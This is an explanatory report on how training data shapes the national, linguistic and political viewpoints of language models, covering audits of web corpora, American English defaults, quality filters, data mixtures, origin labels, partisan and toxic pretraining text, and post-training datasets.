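People disagree about who should set the limit. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, since this would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But writing a list of red lines also requires some moral judgment. Critics of any universal floor add that it tends to be a Western one presented as universal. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence of the floor comes out of a tradition, but reply that each item on it can be tested independently of anyone's preferences. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether officials apply the rules predictably.

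That answer protects facts better than it protects rights. A state that punishes same-sex relations under a clear, uniformly enforced law passes the test of predictability. Kazeev and Phan say that views on gender roles have no external benchmark, so by their own criterion some of those views could count as legitimate trade-offs. They can still apply their minimum standard to certain cases by pointing to outcomes, as when they cite the World Health Organization on the harm that physical punishment does to children. In other cases, a developer who wants human rights as a baseline has to argue for them directly. One argument is that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights passed in 1948 with no votes against, although eight states abstained and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule.

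Many of the 67 countries that punish same-sex relations have lawyers, clergy and activists who oppose the law, write in local languages and appeal to local traditions. Critics who call the inclusion of national viewpoints relativism equate a nation with its majority or its government, and crude labels have the same flaw. If the corpus includes these opponents and its labels identify them, a user who asks what people in such a country think will also get the case for rights as its own citizens make it.

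## What counts of the training text show about countries and languages

Most audits of training text begin with Common Crawl, the source of FineWeb2 and most other open corpora. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) cites evidence that Common Crawl is also the largest component of companies' secret corpora. In Common Crawl's November 2025 release, 42.08% of the content was in English and 6.48% was in Russian, the second most common language.

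These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many people speak each language. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) lists both numbers, and dividing one by the other roughly shows which languages are over- or underrepresented.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
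| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, but German and Japanese have more pages per speaker. Japanese has roughly 20 times as many per speaker as Arabic. Wealth probably explains much of this. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) notes that languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

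The percentages depend on the language classifier. Common Crawl has used CLD2 since 2018. It recognises 160 languages and can assign up to three to a page, according to Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation. For large languages the errors are modest. When *Infini-News* (2026) ran two newer classifiers over 1.36 billion news articles, one labelled 507 million as English and the other 521 million. But an error of that size could overwhelm the count for a small language, since a few million misclassified English pages may outnumber everything its speakers have written.

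The unit of counting matters more. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, which counts websites instead of pages, put English at 49.5% in August 2026. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that English accounts for only about 20% of pages on the whole web and Chinese for 19%. If that is right, Common Crawl has about twice the web's share of English and less than a third of its share of Chinese. Models learn from tokens (words or pieces of words), so a few long documents can also count for more than many short ones. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, Latin makes up 0.3% of the web pages but 4.3% of their tokens.

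The mix of languages in a developer's training text can differ a lot from the mix in the crawl. English made up about 93% of the training text of GPT-3 (2020) and about 90% of that of Llama 2 (2023), more than twice its 42% share of the crawl.

### Where a page comes from

An English page may come from Nigeria or New Zealand, so auditors have looked for signs of origin other than language. In the best-known attempt, in 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, an English corpus filtered from Common Crawl, and checked which countries hosted its pages. According to San Martín's summary, the United States hosted 51.3% of the content and India was second with 3.4%.

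Server location is a poor guide to where a text comes from because publishers rent servers wherever it suits them, and delivery networks store copies of a site in several countries. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Egyptian recipes written in Arabic, which a French network delivers from a .com address. An audit by server would count them as French. The 51.3% counted as American may likewise include a good deal of text by people outside the United States.

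Al Ghussin and colleagues used web addresses instead. They took all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb, which is English, and FineWeb2, which covers other languages, and looked for a country in each address. Their software tries the following in order:

1. An explicit setting in the address, such as "country=ca".
2. A table of 1.3 million sites and parts of sites, which the team had matched to countries using domain endings and the language settings that pages declare.
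3. A country name or code elsewhere in the address, as in "uk.airbnb.com".
4. The domain ending, such as .de or .br, unless people commonly use it outside its country, as they do .tv and .ai.

The method identified a country for 25.61% of the documents. The rest had no usable sign of one. English is the main reason, because the success rate was 57% in an earlier version with only a small sample of the English pages. The largest group was English from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents. This is probably because British sites use .uk while American ones use .com, which names no country, rather than because the British wrote more of the web than Americans.

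To check the labels, the team compared samples of 1,000 addresses with the server's location and the page's declared locale. For labels from the table, the server was in the same country 17 to 22% of the time. Even among the most confident labels, the address, server and locale all agreed in 9.1% of cases. An audit's choice of signal can therefore change the country it assigns to most pages. The comparison doesn't show which signal is right, because none of the three definitively identifies a page's country.

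Common Crawl publishes a simpler count of pages by domain ending. In its 2026 crawls, European endings accounted for 29.70% of pages, Asian ones for 8.89%, South American ones for 2.97% and African ones for 0.61%. North American endings accounted for only 1.59%, again because Americans use .com. Together, .com and .net made up 44.95%. The African figure has more than tripled since 2015, when it was 0.17%, but nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. Some African publishers also use .com, so Africa's actual share is probably higher than 0.61%.

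Ready-made datasets may be more lopsided than the raw web. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of AI datasets, audited text, speech and video collections. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) reports that, on average, less than 0.2% of the data came from South America, and that the proportion did not seem to be improving. The gap between this figure and the 2.97% of crawled pages suggests that the makeup of datasets depends on what people choose to collect and publish, as well as on how much people write.

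Many regions appear in the corpora mostly through English. In the Caribbean, Oceania and Middle Africa, at most 5% of the documents that Al Ghussin and colleagues could place are in the region's main languages other than English, compared with 76% in Central Asia. They found only 546 documents in Chichewa from Malawi, where millions of people speak it. A model can still learn about Malawi from English pages, but these are more likely to come from officials, aid agencies and educated city-dwellers than from Chichewa-speaking farmers.

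The team also compared the topics of pages in the same language from different countries. Topics differed most between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and between Indian and American English. Of the five pairs the team highlighted, the Portuguese pair differed least, but still far more than two random halves of one country's pages. The exact sizes of these differences are not very reliable, because the automatic topic categories matched those of human annotators only 22% of the time.

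### How American English becomes the default

Spelling and vocabulary offer another way to trace national influence. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) followed American English from the training text to the model's answers. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms that differ in spelling, like *color* and *colour*, or in vocabulary, like *truck* and *lorry*, and counted both forms in six corpora.

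They also wanted to catch differences in grammar and phrasing, so they built a score called DiAlign. It cuts a text into overlapping phrases of two to five words and looks up how often each occurs in American and in British books. A phrase that is four times as common in American books gets log₂ 4 = 2 points towards American. A weight then reduces the influence of phrases that barely differ. It equals the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum, here (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, so the phrase contributes 1.2. A phrase that is twice as common in British books contributes 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 to the British side. If the text contained only these two phrases, its American score would be

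1.2 / (1.2 + 0.33) = 0.78

The score gives extra weight to phrases that contain one of the listed word pairs. It identified the right variety of English for 93% of 1,500 news passages, half from HuffPost's American pages and half from the BBC's pages on England.

| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary | American share, DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book Corpus | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
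| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

American forms led in every corpus on every measure. They also led in all 21 public post-training datasets that Nayeem and Rafiei examined, where they made up 76% of 28.9 million occurrences.

The next step was the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Tokenizers usually keep common strings whole and break up rare ones, so a word that needs many tokens was probably rare in the text used to build the tokenizer. GPT-4's tokenizer averaged 2.27 tokens for the American vocabulary items and 2.64 for the British ones. Across nine tokenizers, British vocabulary needed 13 to 19% more tokens. British spellings needed 3 to 5% more in eight of them, while the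 ninth, from the Italian model Velvet, showed no significant difference.

Developers can inherit such preferences without choosing them. StableLM 2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer split every word on both lists exactly as GPT-4's did, because it reused GPT-4's American vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, including their numbering.

Nayeem and Rafiei then measured how well the models predict American and British English. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in one American or British form and kept the pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens. For each sentence, they computed the same penalty that models are trained to minimise. The penalty was higher for the British sentences in all ten models tested, which were five base models and their post-trained versions. The gap was wider after post-training in all five families, but the cause is unknown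 because the developers changed many things at once during post-training.

Finally, ten models answered questions in about 50 words each, and DiAlign classified the answers. The questions contained none of the listed word pairs, so they could not prompt a particular spelling. When the instructions asked simply for English, between 69% and 79% of answers to encyclopaedic questions were classified as American. The developer's country made little difference. The figure was 75% for China's DeepSeek-V3, 74% for France's Mistral Small and 74% for Britain's StableLM 2.

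Asking for British English reduced the American share more in some models than in others. GPT-4o fell from 79% to 45% American, and DeepSeek-V3 from 75% to 42%. On more conversational questions, Llama 3.3 fell from 69% to 30%. StableLM 2 fell only from 74% to 70%, and Velvet and the Emirati model Falcon3 also changed little. Those three are the smallest models in the test, so a lack of capability may explain their results better than anything in their corpora. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow the instruction more reliably.

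A text's spelling does not reliably indicate its viewpoint, since a Korean exporter may write *color* without sharing any American opinion, and a British newspaper may print an American columnist. But if a preference as trivial as spelling can carry over from the training text to the answers of models from six countries, less visible American assumptions, for example about law or healthcare, probably carry over too. Those assumptions may be harder to correct because users rarely know to ask for an alternative, whereas anyone who prefers British spelling can request it.

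### Whom a quality filter removes

Audits of a finished corpus cannot show what its developers removed. Developers now use learned quality filters to make much of that selection. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how they built such a filter for 35 European languages.

Fifteen people with backgrounds in computer science, English studies, physics and mathematics rated 511 English web pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. Each page got three ratings, and at least two raters agreed on 78.5% of pages. The team machine-translated the pages into all 35 languages and tested which language models ranked them most like the humans did. The three best models then rated up to 500,000 pages in each language. The team trained a small network to imitate those ratings, because running large models over billions of pages would cost too much. The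 small network rates about 11,000 pages a minute on one graphics processor. A developer picks a cut-off score and discards the pages below it.

In most languages, the filter ranked pages about as well as the models it imitated, but it did noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque. The test pages in every language were translations from English, so they can show whether the filter recognises a good explanation of photosynthesis in Irish, but hardly whether it recognises good writing on subjects that only Irish speakers write about.

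Older filters had a social bias even within one country. The filter for GPT-3 favoured pages that resembled a reference collection of books, Wikipedia and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it in 2022 and ran it on articles from school newspapers across the United States. Bhatt recounts in *LLM Applications across Locales and Languages* that newspapers from wealthy, educated and urban areas tended to score higher. Lucy and colleagues found wide gaps between world regions for a language identifier and narrow ones for simple rules, which suggests that filters do not all share a single bias.

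Simple filtering rules can differ widely in how much text they remove. Almeida and colleagues applied rules from two English corpora to the same Portuguese pages. The MassiveWeb rules removed about 20% of the pages, and the C4 rules removed about 43%. Portuguese makes up only about 2% of a typical crawl before filtering. Because the percentages cover Portuguese as a whole, they don't show whether pages from Angola and Mozambique are removed at a higher rate than pages from Brazil.

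Learned filters may be better for smaller languages than fixed rules. Ali and colleagues report that their learned filters kept more text than FineWeb2's rules and led to better models. For a language with little text, keeping more of it may matter more to pluralism than removing all bias from the filter.

### From presence to influence

Even a perfect count of pages by country would not show who wrote them. A page with a Kenyan address may be a safari company's brochure, written in London for British tourists. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn against treating their labels as the author's location, nationality or culture. They also found that many combinations of language and country depend on very few sites. In 34% of the combinations whose topics they analysed, more than half the documents came from a single domain. In 83 combinations, every document came from one domain, typically a multilingual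 portal or a site full of machine translations. A corpus could therefore appear to include a small country's text but contain almost nothing written by people who live there.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of their two detectors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was higher in English than in other languages. It was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites, which include the Internet Archive and the European Union's, and 27.5% on the least linked, which are small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. Those small sites are where one would hope to find local voices. If a hairdresser in Nairobi has a chatbot write her website, her page will add to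 the count of Kenyan pages, but much of its language will come from the chatbot's training data.

The amount of text a group supplies is also a poor guide to its influence on a given subject. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) lists English FineWeb crawls from 2013 to 2020 in which state media, some of it editorially independent, accounted for 0.2 to 0.5% of pages. State media could still supply most of a model's training text on a border dispute that few other outlets cover, especially if independent publishers have barred AI crawlers. A country might also supply millions of shopping pages that have no effect on how a model describes that country's history.

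The American English study has the same limitation, even though it follows one preference through every stage. All six corpora favour American forms, as do nearly all the tokenizers, so there is no model trained mainly on British text for comparison. The models' use of American forms could come from pretraining, from post-training data with the same slant, or from both. Separating these causes would require training models that differ only in their text.

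## Experiments that change the pretraining text

Researchers can find out how a body of text affects a model by training several models that differ only in that text. Each variation needs its own training run, so most such experiments use models of at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. These experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size in a commercial model.

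### Mixture weights

Developers who train on many languages often set the mixture weights with a formula that narrows the gap between large and small pools of text:

p_i = n_i^a / Σ_j n_j^a

Here n_i is the amount of text in pool i, p_i is that pool's share of the training run, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. When a = 1, each pool keeps its natural share, and when a = 0, all pools get equal shares. Suppose three languages have pools of 900, 90 and 10 billion tokens, and the training run is 1,000 billion tokens long.

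| Pool | Share if a = 1 | Share if a = 0.3 | Passes through the pool if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 billion tokens | 90% | 57% | 0.6 |
| 90 billion tokens | 9% | 28% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion tokens | 1% | 15% | 14.7 |

Lowering a from 1 to 0.3 raises the smallest language's share of the training text about 15-fold without adding any new text. The model trains on the same 10 billion tokens about 15 times, while more than a third of the largest pool goes unused. Repetition also amplifies whatever is peculiar to a small pool. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that the text for a given language and country may come largely from one website. If one site supplied half of the smallest pool here, its share of the training text would rise from 0.5% to 7%.

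Repeated text is also worth less than fresh text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who carried out 774 training experiments, fitted an equation for the loss of value. If a pool holds U tokens and the model reads D tokens from it, repeats included, the equivalent amount of fresh text is

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The number λ sets how quickly text becomes less useful as the model rereads it. If λ were 0.5, the 147 billion tokens that the model reads from the smallest pool would help as much as about 30 billion fresh ones, and further repetition would add almost nothing. If λ were 0.1, they would help as much as about 85 billion. In the Hindi and Swahili experiments, where the model had to reread its text many times, extra training brought visibly smaller gains.

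Languages also compete for a model's limited capacity. Longpre and colleagues calculate that to support four times as many languages, with equal shares and no loss of quality in any of them, a developer needs 2.74 times as much text in total and a model 1.4 times as large. Each language then needs 32% less text than before, because it benefits from training on the others. The size of the benefit depends on which languages are combined. English was among the five most helpful training languages for 19 of 30 languages, and languages that share a script interfered with each other less than languages that don't.

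How a developer divides the text may matter more than the number of languages. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters on text that was 40% English, with the rest divided among 25 to 400 other languages. With natural shares, the average score on English tests was 50.1% with 25 other languages and 49.6% with 400. When the shares were flattened with an exponent of about 0.3, the scores were 43.2% and 42.1%. They suggest that flattening takes text away from languages related to English, such as German and French, and gives it to very small languages whose text is often noisy. These results are compatible with the larger penalty that Longpre and colleagues calculated for equal shares, which flatten the mix even more than an exponent of 0.3 does.

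Foroutan and colleagues also varied the amount of English. When the training run had a fixed length, the model began to get worse at the other languages once English made up more than about 40% of the text. When English was added to a fixed 90 billion tokens in other languages, the model did not get worse at them, even with English at 60%. The team therefore advises developers to focus on collecting and cleaning more text in small languages, and less on balancing each language's share.

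That advice is sound for language skills, which is what both teams measured, but it may not hold for viewpoints. In the island example, the proportions determined the answer. Adding a lot of English text could leave a model's Swahili intact but still change which country's account of the island it gives in Swahili.

### Labels on news articles

A developer can also leave the mix as it is and mark each text with its origin. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *MAPLE*, using English-language news from 18 countries. They trained pairs of models from scratch. In each pair, one model was trained on articles that began with three lines giving the source URL, country and continent, and the other on the same articles without those lines. Both models had the same design and training settings, and each was trained on 41.9 billion tokens.

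To get questions whose answers depend on the country, the team then had GPT-5.4 draft candidates, checked them automatically against web sources, and kept 1,700 that don't name a country and have different correct answers in two countries. One asks what press coverage would call a pair of kindergarten years that a province has expanded. The answer is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. The questions are supposed to contain no hint of the country, but "province" suggests Canada. Three people reviewed 50 of the questions, and a majority accepted 46.

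Each question went to the model twice, once with Canada named in the prompt and once with the United States. The model passed if it scored "JK-SK" higher than "Pre-K-K" for Canada and lower for the United States. A model unaffected by the country would never pass, because it would rank the two answers in the same order both times. The table shows how often models passed. Both columns come from prompts that included the location, so they differ only in the training text.

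| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% | 1.74 |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% | 2.77 |

The labels helped a little. Tripling the size of the unlabelled model added 15 points, several times as much as the labels added at either size. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that the gain from labels grew with the model. It grew in points but fell from 29% of the unlabelled model's rate to 13%, so it is hard to guess what labels would do for a model a hundred times as large. They also trained each version only once, and two runs on identical text can differ somewhat by chance.

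Ordinary models can also use a location in the prompt. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with 3 billion parameters, was trained on far more text and passed 25.3% of the questions when the prompt gave the country. Labels in the training text can give models this ability, and a larger and more varied corpus may do so too.

The team compared versions with different labels by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The URL alone gave nearly the full benefit. Country and continent names helped less on their own and added little when combined with the URL. About 43% of the URLs contain a country code, often as the domain ending, and a URL also identifies the outlet. Developers could therefore keep the URL at the top of each page without working out which country the page belongs to. Using URLs would also weaken one objection to national labels, because a URL distinguishes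 Meduza from both Latvian newspapers and outlets inside Russia.

Training on labels may make a model perform worse for users who don't mention a country. In a check with a different model design, a model trained on labels predicted labelled articles better than a matching model trained without them (perplexity of 9.33 against 9.85), but it predicted unlabelled articles worse (10.45 against 9.97). The differences are small, and a developer could probably reduce the harm by leaving the labels off part of the training text. But most people don't give a URL when they ask a chatbot a question, so a commercial model would usually have to work without labels.

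Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models on text from three of the four continents in the corpus and tested them on the missing one. Leaving out any continent made predictions worse on that continent's news and on the combined test, and labels did not make up for the missing text. The word "Kenya" in a prompt does not supply the facts a model would have learned from Kenyan newspapers. In this corpus, though, "Europe" means only Britain and Ireland, and "America" means only the United States, Canada and Jamaica.

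The same experiment also tested separate models, each trained on news from only one continent. These models predicted their own continent's news better than the rest. A single model trained on labelled news from all four continents came close to each of them on that continent's news and did better on the combined test. This is a point in favour of labels for a developer who can train only one model.

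MAPLE mainly tests local facts, such as which office runs the census. It is much less clear whether labels also teach a model whose values a text expresses. The labelled model with 3 billion parameters scored 8.4 points higher than the unlabelled one on a test of opinions from international surveys and 5.1 points higher on a test of social norms, but no higher on a test built from the World Values Survey. In all of these comparisons, only the labelled model had the location in its prompt, so the gains could come entirely from the prompt. Other researchers have put cultural tags on post-training data, where values are easier to target.

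### Counting dishes and clothes

Researchers can also search a finished model's training text for the origin of its answers, which takes less compute than training new models but gives weaker evidence about causes. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* with OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public and searchable. They gave the model prompts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions on food and 300 on clothing for each of 110 cultures.

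For every dish or garment in the answers, they counted the documents that mention it close to the name of the culture and don't mainly discuss other cultures. They then divided this count by the number of all documents that mention the item. If one culture's ratio was far higher than the others', they concluded that the model had memorised the link between the item and that culture. Biryani passed this test for India, while roast turkey passed it for none of the cultures in their example.

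The model had memorised more items for cultures that appeared in more documents. The rank correlation between the two counts, which is 1 if they put the cultures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had memorised at least one dish for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45.

Even so, memorised items made up only 4% of the answers about food and under 1% of those about clothing. Items that the model gave for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken, rice, jeans and T-shirts, made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers. Almost all of these generic garments appear in the corpus at least a thousand times as often as the memorised ones. The share of memorised dishes ranged from none for Trinidad to 42% for Mexico. The model also gave items from one culture in answers about another,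 such as kimonos for Koreans. The more documents there were about a culture's food or clothing, the more often this happened with its items.

A developer who includes a few thousand pages about Trinidadian cooking may see no trace of them in the model's ordinary answers, because generic text outweighs them. The same could happen to national viewpoints. A model trained on a small country's account of a border dispute may still give the bland version that appears everywhere.

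These are correlations from one model, and nobody retrained OLMo with more text about Trinidad to see whether its answers changed. A generic answer can also be correct, since plenty of people in Trinidad eat chicken. Dolma is an English corpus, so the counts mostly reflect how often English-language pages mention a culture and are a poor measure of how much its members write in their own languages.

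### Partisan text

An early experiment changed the political leaning of the text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, took RoBERTa and GPT-2, two models from 2019, and continued their pretraining on six collections of text. These contained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning writing, taken separately from news outlets and from the discussion site Reddit. The team filtered out hateful posts to avoid creating hateful models. (Researchers have since used continued pretraining to study Chinese state text.)

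They measured the result with the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to give a social score and an economic score, each between −10 and 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest shift they highlight was in RoBERTa after training on left-leaning Reddit text, when its social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, and news text by 0.64. Training on more partisan text, or repeating it more often, did not push the scores to the extremes.

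The leanings carried over into practical tasks. Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false statements. The version pretrained on left-leaning news was slightly better at recognising hate speech against Black people than the one pretrained on right-leaning Reddit posts, at 89.9% compared with 88.0%. The right-leaning version was slightly better at recognising hate speech against white people, at 86.9% compared with 86.2%. Models were less likely to flag false statements from media that shared their leaning. Combining the partisan models' predictions raised accuracy on false statements to 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best partisan model alone and 88.8% for the original RoBERTa.

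That last result supports keeping several viewpoints available and separate, since the combined system could correct one side's blind spots with the other's judgement. The experiment shows that a political leaning can pass from ordinary text to a model and then to the model's decisions. But its numbers can't be used to estimate how far a national viewpoint would move a current model, because the models tested are tiny and obsolete and the compass test is built around Western debates.

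### Removing text before training

Developers often remove offensive text from a corpus, assuming that a model can't reproduce what it wasn't trained on. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways to make each model less toxic. The most effective was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text.

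The table gives the average toxicity of the models' responses to prompts about ethnic minorities and other groups. An automatic rater scored toxicity from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt that asks for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
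| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic without treatment but less toxic after every treatment. The reduction in toxicity relative to the other model was large with steering and slight with example answers. Strong steering made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had little effect on this. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and less well when the share was higher. Li, Chen and colleagues explain that a model trained on more examples of toxicity forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which later treatment can suppress without disturbing much else.

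They also tried an older method that resembles labelling by origin. It adds a sentence before each training text to label it as toxic or non-toxic, and later begins the model's prompt with the non-toxic label. This lowered the score to 19.0, about as low as strong steering of the clean model did, but it barely helped on a second set of prompts.

A model trained on a government's official line might similarly form a distinct representation of it, which post-training could use to teach the model to attribute the line to that government. None of these experiments tested this, and there are two reasons to doubt it would work. Almost everyone agrees that less toxicity is better, so researchers know which way to steer a model, but people disagree about who owns a disputed island. Also, in the partisan experiment, models trained on one side's media became worse at detecting that side's falsehoods.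 The results may differ because the 4chan posts were mixed with a larger amount of contrasting text, whereas each partisan model's additional text came from one side only. If so, adding state media to a corpus would be safer when the corpus also contains independent reporting.

Removal can work well when the target is a specific body of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could be used in weapons. They filtered the training text with a list of technical terms, in some cases adding a classifier that kept harmless documents the list had flagged, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The stricter filter, the list alone, removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models' other abilities did not suffer, and in one of two test formats they did no better than chance on questions about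 the dangerous material. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

The filtered models lacked the missing facts, but when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, they used it about as readily as unfiltered models did.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried having a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, but found no compelling benefit over removing them. They suspect that the errors never added up to a coherent false belief because the model rewrote each paper separately. This fits Krestnikov's finding that small models learn consistent errors far more readily than random ones. An official line that hundreds of outlets repeat consistently would be much easier to learn than the errors in those papers.

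Filtering succeeded for biology, though other teams had found it unreliable against toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues speculate, but have not tested, that filtering is better suited to precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus than to general tendencies, such as rudeness or loyalty to a set of principles, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

A national viewpoint contains both precise knowledge and general tendencies. A's legal case for the island, with its treaties, dates and maps, is precise knowledge, which a thorough filter could probably remove for good. The habit of writing as if the island belonged to A is closer to a general tendency, and it would survive in the everyday pages that the filter misses. If the speculation is right, a developer who excludes the dispute could end up with a model that assumes A owns the island but cannot explain A's reasons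 or B's objections. A search tool could supply those arguments, since filtered models can use what is in the prompt.

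## What post-training does to the viewpoints a model has learned

Most of the experiments above changed the pretraining text, but the public uses models that have also been through post-training. Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Preference training then teaches the model to favour the better of two answers to the same question, and many developers also train the model on graded tasks. Any of these stages could weaken or hide a viewpoint that the model learned from the web.

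### How much culture the training sets contain

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the text at each stage relates to a particular culture. The team at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, used the company's model Command A to tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. The tags recorded each sample's subject, its task, the place it was about and whether it had cultural content. The team defined cultural content broadly, to include customs, manners, moral and political attitudes, stereotypes, and passing references such as a wedding budget in rupees.

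| Dataset | Use | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web pages in many languages | 64.99% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 12.06% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.89% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in step-by-step reasoning | 0.76% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning, with prompts by contributors from many countries | 67.99% |

Sahu and colleagues attribute the drop after pretraining mainly to a shift towards mathematics, code and science. Mathematics makes up less than 0.1% of their CulturaX sample, 42% of Dolci and 89% of OpenThoughts.

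Their figures for each subject show that this shift in subjects explains between a quarter and a little over half of the 53-point drop, depending on the direction of the calculation. Dolci would be 26% cultural if it had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own cultural share within each subject. With Dolci's mix of subjects, CulturaX's cultural share would fall to 35%. The rest of the drop happens within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for example, the cultural share falls from 88% to 49%.

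Part of that remaining drop may come from the method. Command A tagged whole web pages in CulturaX but only the users' prompts in the post-training sets, and a web page is longer than a one-line request, so it is more likely to mention a holiday or a currency. The prompt "Write a poem about autumn" has no cultural content, but the example answer might mention pumpkins and Thanksgiving. The CulturaX sample also included 100,000 English pages and up to 10,000 pages in every other language, which gives small languages far more weight than they have on the web.

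Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Three native speakers per language tagged 100 prompts in each of six languages, with Chinese in both scripts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on culture ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. They agreed much more on which place a prompt was about, except in Korean. With agreement on culture this low, the difference between Dolci's 12% and UltraFeedback's 18% means little. The drop from 65% to 12% is more likely to be real, although the annotators checked only prompts, not web pages.

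Adding languages did little to raise the share of cultural text in the datasets. As the team added them from the largest to the smallest, that share levelled off while the number of places kept rising. Translated mathematics problems, for example, add a language without adding anything about the places where people speak it. Coverage of places was also uneven. The 50 places that appeared most often in CulturaX's cultural text included only one country each from Africa, South America and North America. Among cultural pages in Spanish with an identifiable place, 32% were about Spain and 13% about Mexico, which has more than twice as many people.

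A place tag shows a text's subject, not its viewpoint. Most of the cultural samples at every stage contained facts or general references, and few expressed attitudes. The funnel is therefore good evidence that post-training sets rarely deal with particular countries, but only indirect evidence about national viewpoints. Nayeem and Rafiei found that the preference for American English in post-training data was slightly stronger in the datasets for preference training and safety, at 81%.

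### Which country a model picks

Counts of training data can't show whether a model's answers become narrower. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, tested this by asking eight models about culture without naming a country. They wrote 1,320 questions, such as "What values shape family life?", and told the models to choose the place themselves. Translation into 24 languages brought the total to 31,680 questions. Another model listed the countries mentioned in the answers.

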